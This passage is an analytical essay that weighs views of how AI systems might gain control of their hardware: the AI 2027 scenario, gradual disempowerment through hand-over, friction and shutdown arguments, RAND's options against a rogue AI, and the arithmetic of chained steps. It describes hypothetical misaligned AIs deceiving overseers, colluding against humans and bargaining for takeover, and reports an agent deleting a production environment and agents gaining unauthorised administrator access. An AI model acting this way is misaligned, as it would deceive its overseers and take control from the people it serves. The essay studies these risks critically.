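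In this story, Agent-4 runs with OpenBrain's permission throughout, so there is no rogue deployment. It has no reason to escape, since the company will give it more responsibility if it stays. It also doesn't rely on earnings of its own. Investors and governments willingly pay for the physical work, which comes late, after people have lost the ability to correct the AI. The authors suggest that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, nine months after the superhuman programmer appears and more than two years before anyone is killed.

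AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives numbers close to Karnofsky's, but for a much earlier date. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, at fifty times human speed, on 6 per cent of its computing power. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed, or more than 800 million if the company used all of its computing power. These copies would also be far more capable than Karnofsky's, so the scenario does not test his claim that human-level ability would be enough.

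The authors have revised their dates several times. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. By early 2026, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was late 2029, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The group counts coding as automated when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

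In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They also lowered their estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because their earlier calculations had left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Some of the scenario's predictions had failed. For example, China did not seem to have merged its AI projects, and security at the leading companies was worse than in the scenario. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group would like a slowdown, and in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

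A score of 70 to 90 per cent is impressive for a scenario this specific, but it covers only the period up to the middle of 2026. The authors graded predictions about things such as AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programming. Their success is some reason to trust their dates for the automation of research. The takeover depends on later events, such as whether a committee would keep using an AI that its own researchers suspected and whether an army would take that AI's advice, and the score is much weaker evidence about those.

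### Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, so perhaps no one system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable objection to many stories about a single dangerous AI, but not to his own argument, because he compares the number and resources of all AI systems with those of all humans. If the systems wanted something different from what people want, and were willing to work together to get it, competition between the companies that built them would not help.

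This reply depends on the AIs being willing and able to cooperate with each other against people. Karnofsky's essay assumes they would. When readers asked why, he said there was no clear answer, but that the chance seemed at least reasonably high if developers trained all the systems in similar ways. The events of July 2026 only partly support him, because they involved agents from one company. Patel draws the hopeful conclusion from the same evidence that having many different kinds of model would be safer, since an independently built one might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra agrees that openly available models are valuable for research, but she doubts they could keep the most advanced systems in check, because they would be much less capable.

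Even AIs with similar aims might not trust each other. Human cartels often break down because each member can gain by cheating on the rest. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs solve this problem by jointly designing a successor that is bound to pursue their compromise and letting it replace them both. *AI 2027* says that nobody could build such a successor today, and that it would become possible only once someone had learned to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intended. Until then, two misaligned AIs might have as much to fear from each other as from people.

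Steven Veld imagines a more evenly matched contest in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Three American companies are within a month of each other, and a Chinese one is further behind. Two of the resulting AIs are misaligned and join forces, while a third, Elara-3, is loyal to people. The misaligned pair estimate only a 10 per cent chance of a successful takeover, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Humanity survives and keeps the Earth, but gives up three-quarters of space's resources.

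A balance of power does help in this story, because one of the rivals is on humanity's side and has enough computing power to make war unattractive. Veld is unsure whether a greater variety of AIs would be good overall, since it makes both loyal and disloyal ones more likely. People would also have to know which AIs were loyal. When the American government has Elara-3 and the misaligned Agent-4 test each other, Agent-4 casts enough doubt on its accuser that human experts find the results ambiguous. The president has to shut one down without being sure which is misaligned, and happens to choose correctly.

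## The view that people would hand control over

On the hand-over view, companies and governments give AI systems control of machines, power and supplies because they do the work well, so the AI systems don't need to seize anything. By the time anyone wants that control back, recovering it has become too expensive or too difficult. The people in charge approve each step knowing what it is, and it gives them what they wanted. There may be no hidden purpose, unlike in Karnofsky's essay and the story of Sable, where the steps look harmless but serve one.

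Useful steps can add up to something harmful when whoever delegates gets the benefit but everyone shares the risk. In a hypothetical example, 20 companies rely on the same power grid. Delegating operations to AI saves a company $10 million a year, but it also makes the grid slightly more fragile, which adds $1 million a year of expected damage to every company, including the one that delegated. Each company is therefore $9 million a year better off if it delegates, whatever the others do. But if all 20 delegate, each saves $10 million and loses $20 million, so all the companies end up worse off even though every manager made the right decision for their own company.

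### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen to a whole society. It builds on earlier versions of the idea by Paul Christiano and by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. The paper first argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people's labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

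Firms need workers, so they have to pay them. Workers spend their wages on things they want, which gives other firms a reason to produce those things. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, people would earn a smaller share of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats too many of them loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a rentier state, which is funded by income from oil or other natural resources. Rentier governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say. A state that taxed AI companies and staffed its offices and police with AI would be similarly free to ignore people.

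Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to spread less. That check weakens if AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and weakens further if AI systems also make up much of the audience.

Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep influence in the others. People who lose their jobs can normally ask the state for help, but a state that no longer needs them has less reason to give it, and companies that have grown rich through automation can lobby against that help. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, people could become unable to get enough resources to stay alive.

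The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of people's influence depends on their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still try hard to please them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Explicit control can evidently last a long time when the state has other sources of income or when a group has stopped working. But no one has seen a rich society that needs hardly anybody's labour. Pensioners live in societies that need other people's work, and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs.

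### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates this kind of slow loss from the sudden disasters in most writing on AI. She calls a risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's prospects. An "accumulative" risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

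A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, reaches nearly every part of society and accelerates immediately, while an accumulative one starts with many AI systems, spreads through particular sectors and builds up as the disruptions make each other worse. Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots and wars follow because the earlier damage has left countries unable to cooperate on a response.

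One objection is that humanity survived and recovered when earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Those connections spread trouble faster, but they also let unaffected regions send help, so they don't by themselves make a collapse permanent.

The hand-over view has similar causes to accumulative risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many AI systems acting at once. But Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't end with AI in control of its hardware, because a blackout across three continents would also shut down many data centres. For people to hand over control and be unable to recover it, the AI systems have to keep working, and the greatest danger may come from systems that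 work so well that nobody wants to remove them.

### Why caution might lose

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will give superintelligent systems control of important infrastructure "willingly and enthusiastically", and that the systems could then use it for their own ends, or to build power supplies and supply chains that no human supervises. The essay is part of a series that presents the views of individual writers, not those of the institute.

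The essay's first example is Google, which in 2016 used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Companies soon treat a gain like that as normal, and engineers design the next system assuming that AI will be part of it. People also tend to give the most work to the best AI available. If a future system is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will therefore probably be running much of the economy already.

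MIRI's essay uses two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AIs to show why caution would lose. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows them. If the AIs reliably trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Another example shows why it would be hard to stop using AI. A hospital that adopts AI goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted, but would now mean letting 100 more people die every week.

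Trading rewards speed more than most work does. A trader can make up for a bad trade with thousands of others, but a single mistake by a grid operator can black out a city. When mistakes are that damaging, a firm may need a team that checks recommendations to stay in business. Many electricity utilities are also regulated local monopolies, so a cautious one doesn't lose its customers to a reckless one nearby. We should therefore expect competition to speed up delegation more in cloud computing than on the grid.

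### From advice to dependence

People could hand control of a data centre or a power grid to AI in four stages. At first the AI only gives advice. Then it prepares actions for a person to approve, and later it acts without approval. Finally, the staff who could have done the work by hand leave or forget how.

Most documented uses of AI on the power grid are still advisory. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of the process of connecting new power plants. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage the grid and support its operators in real time, according to Larson (2026)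 in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it or why. This has limited wider use so far. If utilities went ahead anyway, the lack of a record would also make bad advice harder to trace.

In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked data centre operators which decisions they would let an adequately trained AI make. The Uptime Institute is a research and advisory organisation for the industry. About 600 operators answered this question each year.

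| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

Operators are more than twice as willing to let AI interpret an alarm as to let it adjust the cooling, even within fixed limits, though these answers cover what they would permit rather than what they have done. Suppliers expect faster change. In a separate Uptime Institute survey of 341 suppliers (2026), 37 per cent expected their clients to use AI with human intervention for all or most operational decisions within a year. Fewer than one in ten expected clients to rely on AI alone. Suppliers are probably too optimistic about products they hope to sell, but even they mostly expect people to stay involved.

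An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests how human approval can disappear. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, as The Decoder recounts. Amazon disputes this. The company blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

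The software company Docker replies that the choice of access controls was itself a decision about delegation. Kiro had the same permissions as a human engineer, but a colleague would normally have asked an engineer whether they were sure. This seems right even if Amazon's account is correct. A company can lose the step of human approval without deciding to remove it, by giving an agent permissions designed for its staff. The damage was small, affecting one service in parts of mainland China, and the agent was managing software, not generators or cooling equipment.

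There is much less evidence that staff are losing the ability to do the work. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that AI tools could erode workers' skills and calls this "an often-overlooked operational risk". More than half of the operators in Donnellan and colleagues' survey already have difficulty finding qualified candidates. AI could help companies fill some jobs more quickly by simplifying them, but people who learn only the simplified job may not be able to do the original one when the AI fails.

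### Whether people could take the work back

One objection is that people can reverse the handover as long as they keep the authority to change or withdraw the AI's role and have staff or another system able to do its work.

Recent events give this objection some support. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory and gave staff more training, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In New York, the Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. Utilities will also have to report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes uses such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of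 vegetation near power lines. The regulators acted while people could still do most of the work. Their concern was a "growing dependency" on AI, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

Better AI does not always lead to more delegation. AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2024, but the share of data-centre operators who would trust a trained AI with operational decisions fell from 76 per cent to 58 per cent (FOSS Force, 2024). Donnellan and colleagues found that trust fell again for most uses in 2026, probably because operators had heard repeated reports of errors. Competition can also slow adoption, because the few companies with experience of specialised AI keep their results secret to protect their advantage, which leaves others with few examples to follow.

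Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more general criticism that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would hold it back. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have historically organised against new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed their course. This history is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. It doesn't show that the opposition would win, and Jedlička expects a wider range of outcomes, some of them abrupt.

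Defenders of the hand-over view reply that an operator that withdraws its AI puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that keep theirs. They also reply that there may no longer be anything to replace the AI with, which I find the stronger argument for infrastructure.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and companies will stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over a job, even before AI can do that job. A regulator can vote to give decisions back to people, but training experienced engineers takes years. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that requiring human oversight would be enough. Such a rule achieves little if the person who must approve each action no longer knows the work well enough to judge it.

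AWS could impose peer review quickly because it still employed plenty of engineers who could do the reviewing. The reversals so far therefore show that people can take work back from AI while they still have replacements for it, which both sides accept. Operators could test whether they still have replacements by occasionally running a site without its AI for a day. Doing without AI everywhere at once would be much harder, for political reasons as much as engineering ones.

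### Where the view needs no misaligned aim

The takeover views also rely on people handing over control. In Cotra's route, a company gives more and more of its work to agents that a hidden group controls, and in *AI 2027* officials trust Agent-5 because its advice is good. These views also share the idea that each gain makes the next one easier, though here the gains are responsibilities people grant rather than money the AI earns. MIRI's essay also resembles them in assuming that AI systems will at some point develop goals incompatible with human survival. Delegation only removes those systems' need to fight for the infrastructure.

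Kulveit and colleagues don't need that assumption. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose power even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power or scheming. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked. The pressure to acquire more would come from companies and states competing with their rivals, so premise 1 would hold for the institutions even if it didn't hold for the AI. Tests for deception wouldn't detect a problem, because no system would be deceiving anyone.

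How far this view holds depends on what the AI systems are like. An AI that simply followed its owner's instructions would speed up the handover, while one that cared about people's long-term interests might warn them that they were becoming dependent and help them agree on limits.

The conclusion is also weaker than premise 5. Thousands of AI systems could be running the world's data centres, grids and factories for companies that people still owned on paper, while no person or AI could direct the whole system. People would then have lost control of the hardware, but no single AI system would have gained it. If some of those systems had aims of their own, however, they would already have administrative control that people had freely given them, and perhaps many of the robots and supply chains they would need to be self-sufficient.

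## The view that friction, rivals and shutdown would break the chain

On the friction view, an AI system that tried to gain control of its hardware would run into so many delays and obstacles that people would stop it. Many sceptics accept that AI will become far more capable, but they doubt that capability turns into control as easily as the other views assume.

Friction usually slows a takeover without making it impossible. A chain of steps that takes twenty years is much easier to break than one that takes a week, but the friction view still depends on people noticing what is happening, agreeing to act and having some way to shut the system down.

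### Whether capability brings power

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They agree that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people lose control only if a capable system gains a great deal of power and then uses it against them. They think people who fear superintelligence focus on giving AI the right goals because they are too pessimistic about keeping power away from capable systems.

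Engineers already have ways to limit a system's power. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop it automatically if it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make its actions easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve them without checking. They also expect organisations to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would switch it off long before they put it in charge of a factory.

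This is an argument against premise 2, that the system can act on the world through networks and code. If every organisation limited its AI systems this well, the chain could not start. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that intelligence alone is not enough. They extend their distinction between capability, autonomy and access into a formula for the power of a system in use:

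effective power = F(capability, autonomy, resources, authority, coordination; surroundings)

Authority here means the decisions a system may make on someone's behalf, and the surroundings include the controls on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify F, so nobody can calculate a system's power this way.

The same analysis also gives reason to doubt that the limits would last. Operators often give a system broad access for convenience, and the system may be technically able to do more than its owners meant to authorise. The limits on the first day are therefore weak evidence of the limits a year later. The agents that gained administrator access to a cluster in July 2026 did so at OpenAI, which has more experience with AI agents than almost any of its customers.

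*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that such precautions suit only the early stages, when AI is close to human level. It compares a misaligned superintelligence to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an agency with powerful enemies must also worry that its own staff are spies. Stealing paperclips would expose a misaligned robot, but a system clever enough to behave well until people trusted it would pass every minor test.

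Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. Spy-catchers lack this advantage, which helps only as far as developers understand what they find. A bigger gap in their argument is military AI, which they deliberately leave out because they think it needs separate analysis. Armed forces that depend on AI are part of both Cotra's route and *AI 2027*.

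### How quickly organisations adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to take decades to transform the economy. Electricity did little to raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely expand each trial very far beyond the last. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

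Slow adoption matters most for the hand-over view. An AI system cannot run a power grid whose operators only let it give advice. The delay would also give regulators time to act, though it would not stop people from eventually handing over control.

AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Guide* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things, so neither figure means much unless we know what the doctors let the AI decide.

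A takeover might not need many adopters. *AI 2027* depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and Cotra's route begins inside a single AI company. AI companies face little regulation and are better than anyone at using their own products. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does little to block a route that starts inside one. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

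Agents' unreliability, another cause of delay, has shrunk since Narayanan and Kapoor described it in 2025 as a major barrier to automating real work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Most of the work still fell short, but unreliability now explains much less of the delay than it did a year ago.

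Narayanan and Kapoor think laws, habits and institutions would slow things down even if AI became reliable, and that an AI system cannot change those by improving its own design. They concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. People still direct that research, but the possibility of recursive self-improvement matters more now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the note. In June 2026 their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology".

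### How much intelligence is worth

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that intelligence brings as much power as people assume. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the world. The American is more powerful because of other people's discoveries and because so many people now cooperate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. By this reasoning, an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society.

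This is a good argument against a sudden leap by one moderately superhuman system. It also weakens premise 3, that each gain makes further gains easier. An AI system's earnings would normally go to its owner, and people might refuse to let it own property or hold a position of trust. If so, the system could do a lot of valuable work without becoming more powerful.

But an agent can have power without owning anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts as power anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, including control of computing and energy technology. By that definition, an agent that manages a company's servers has some power even though the company owns them. Cotra's hidden group could use those servers without receiving a wage.

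Grace's comparison also has less force against the numbers view. She accepts that a set of AI systems might be more capable together than a large number of people, and guesses that they would coordinate better than people and learn better from what humanity has written down. A million such systems would be more like a society than a lone genius, although they would still have to obtain equipment and cooperation.

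Progress in some fields doesn't require the effort of a whole society. Grace observes that if nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could outdo all of humanity by solving it. This has started to happen. In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, settling a question that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Unlike a proof, though, a chip factory needs thousands of suppliers as well as good ideas.

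Another objection is that some tasks leave little "headroom", or room for improvement above human ability. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a competent adult, and forecasting the weather months ahead may be impossible at any level of intelligence. *The Power of Intelligence* notes that if the most powerful mind physics allows could not do something, no weaker mind could either. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

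The forecasting prediction is now close to failing. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The tie could mean that both teams have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the AI systems are about to overtake the professionals. The next few rounds should help to show which is true.

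Persuasion matters more than weather forecasting in the takeover scenarios, because the AI systems in them need human helpers. Grace also notes that there tends to be more room for improvement in competitive tasks, where success means doing better than an opponent. A struggle for control would be such a task, so limits on weather forecasting give little reason to expect an AI system to fail at it.

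Grace's last argument is that the reasoning behind the case for AI risk would also apply to companies. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do things that no individual could, yet hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity. If something holds companies back, she argues, anyone making the case for AI risk must explain why it would not hold AI back too. A possible answer is Kulveit and colleagues' point that institutions are restrained by their need for people. AI would remove that restraint only once it no longer needed people's help, so the comparison is more reassuring about the next few years than about a fully automated economy. Grace thinks it is reasonable to worry about AI but sees no way to conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

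### Knowledge that comes only from experiments

Thinking faster doesn't help much with questions that only an experiment can answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of drug trials and economic policies. Such experiments affect people's lives, so they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to run vastly more of them.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with half the time spent on thinking and half on experiments. An AI system that thought 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about 18 days, but the project would still take just over five years. If the system also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the project would take about two and a half years.

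The important question is therefore how many experiments a clever system would need. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars needed decades, because people learn more from each hour on the road. AI might become at least as good as people at learning from limited data.

Results from 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins with some help from specialised models. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory, according to UA.News, so scientists would have to test about nine for each success. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a late-stage trial of a lung-scarring drug it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another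 three to four years if all goes well. AI can greatly reduce the number of candidates to test, but it cannot shorten the time patients take to respond to a drug.

These delays are a strong objection to Yudkowsky's story, in which a system goes from a discovery to a new physical technology in about a week. They don't make self-sufficiency impossible, since people developed mines, power stations and chip factories through experiments, and AI systems could do the same. The delays offer almost no protection against administrative control or independence from the host, because neither requires new physical technology.

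### Whether people would notice in time

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that shutting down a model is often practical and effective when it runs on known machines. But people have to recognise the danger before they can respond.

Grace is fairly optimistic about this. If AI systems at first do only a small share of the world's thinking, mostly on tasks people set them, any early attempts to gain power should be small and slow. People could then learn from those attempts before facing a serious one. Some safeguards work even if nobody understands the problem. For example, an automatic limit can stop a system that exceeds its budget, whether the cause is a plot or a programming mistake.

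However, automatic limits work only on warning signs that someone has thought to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki add that tests can miss behaviour that appears only in different conditions, and that AI systems may make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to inspect. Delay can also make the response harder. If 100 unauthorised copies doubled every month, there would be 6,400 after six months. That growth rate is invented, and real incidents are a better guide to how long detection takes.

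### Whether they would agree to act

Someone who suspects a system has to weigh the cost of switching it off against the chance that the suspicion is right. The usual rule is to act when

chance of danger × expected damage > cost of shutdown

If officials thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a system was dangerous, they should switch it off as long as doing so would cause less than 5 per cent of the harm they feared. But both sides of this comparison change over time. Shutdown causes little harm early on, when the evidence of danger is weak. By the time the evidence is strong, so many services may depend on the system that switching it off would cause a lot of harm.

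Some encouraging precedents support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, and losing its licence was a major reason it fell behind. People will also evidently give up a useful technology when it frightens them, since accidents at nuclear power stations provoked a backlash that led many countries to severely limit nuclear power.

In those cases, though, everyone could see that something had gone wrong and who was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm and regulators have been slow to act. An AI system that was quietly gaining control would look more like the social media case, at least until it did something dramatic.

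Rival AI systems could lower that cost by offering a replacement, provided they were trustworthy themselves.

The decision might also fall to governments, which would have to make it under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a research organisation, ran four times. Participants played a committee of senior American national security officials meeting after rogue AI agents had begun a global cyberattack. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss the options and recommend a response. A committee that met months before such an attack would have more options but much less evidence, and its members might find it harder to agree.

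### Whether they would have the means

Shutting down one machine may not stop everything the AI system has set in motion. Other copies may be running elsewhere, and people or software may already have acted on its output. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the ability to intervene as a property of the whole arrangement. It depends on whether the right components can be found and isolated, who has the authority to stop them, and what can take over their work. Extra copies make shutdown safer when the service is useful but harder when it is dangerous.

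*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, considers three drastic responses to the worst case, an AI system that has already spread around the world. A government could in principle carry out any of them quickly and without waiting for others to agree. The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* ranks them roughly by how much collateral damage they would do.

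The least damaging option would be to send another AI system after the rogue one. One version would use "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that colonise computer systems. But people would then have to control these programs too, which could be difficult because they can change their own code.

A government could instead try to shut down large parts of the internet. This may be practically impossible because the network has so many cables and so much redundancy, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Even a successful shutdown would leave data centres running offline, and it would also disconnect banks, shops and emergency services.

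The most destructive option is to explode a nuclear weapon in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics below. The United States produced a powerful pulse in 1962 by detonating a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Doing so today could provoke nuclear retaliation from a country that mistook it for an attack. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the three options reliable.

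Shutdown can still work in some cases. A company that finds suspicious agents on one cluster can switch that cluster off without affecting the rest of the internet. Even if a system had spread further, people would keep some influence over it as long as its machines depended on human upkeep. For example, utilities could cut the power to particular data centres if they knew which ones to choose and had the authority to do it. The drastic options look so bad because they are meant for a situation in which less drastic ones have already failed.

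People can improve their chances by preparing before anything goes wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, and Narayanan and Kapoor centre their own proposals on it. A shutdown requires staff who can still do the work without AI and backups that don't depend on whatever people might need to switch off. An emergency plan that relies on the internet, for example, would be useless during an internet shutdown.

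## How the probabilities of the steps combine

On the friction view, an AI system would have to overcome one obstacle after another, and a long run of successes sounds unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any particular path, including the one in their story of Sable, is unlikely, but they think the outcome is probable because many paths lead to it. Both positions depend on how probabilities combine, so arithmetic can settle part of the disagreement.

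Details make a story easier to picture, and so easier to believe. But adding a detail can't raise the story's probability and usually lowers it, because that detail has to be true as well. "A storm will cut off the city's power next winter" is easier to imagine than "the city will lose power next winter", but it can't be more likely, because a storm that cuts off the power is only one way for the city to lose it. People who judge the more detailed claim to be more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Readers of a takeover story can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the whole danger because that particular story requires many things to go right.

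### Multiplying the steps

The chance that every step in a chain of n steps succeeds is:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n−1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that step 2 works if step 1 has worked. The rule is a theorem, so it holds for any chain of steps.

The probability that a whole chain succeeds falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, given that all the earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.11. With 24 steps at 0.95 each, the chance is about 0.29. For the 24-step chain to succeed nine times out of ten, each step would need a chance of about 0.996, which would seem overconfident as a forecast for any single step.

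The probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Imagine a large jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first bean is blue is one in three. The chance that the first ten are all blue is also one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are too. Multiplying ten one-thirds together would give the wrong answer, about 1 in 59,000, because it treats the colour of each bean as independent of the others.

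The steps of a takeover wouldn't depend on each other completely, but their success could share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system is far more capable than whatever opposes it. If it is, each of ten steps works 98 per cent of the time. If it isn't, each works half the time. The first step then has a 64 per cent chance of working. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying ten such chances gives about 1 per cent for the whole series. The correct figure is about 25 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the system is far more capable. After five steps have succeeded, the chance that the system is far more capable rises to about 93 per cent, and the chance that the sixth step will work rises to 94 per cent.

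Success at one step can also make later steps harder. An early gain might attract attention, and a small risk of being caught at each step adds up over a long chain. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities would then overestimate the chance of completing the chain.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

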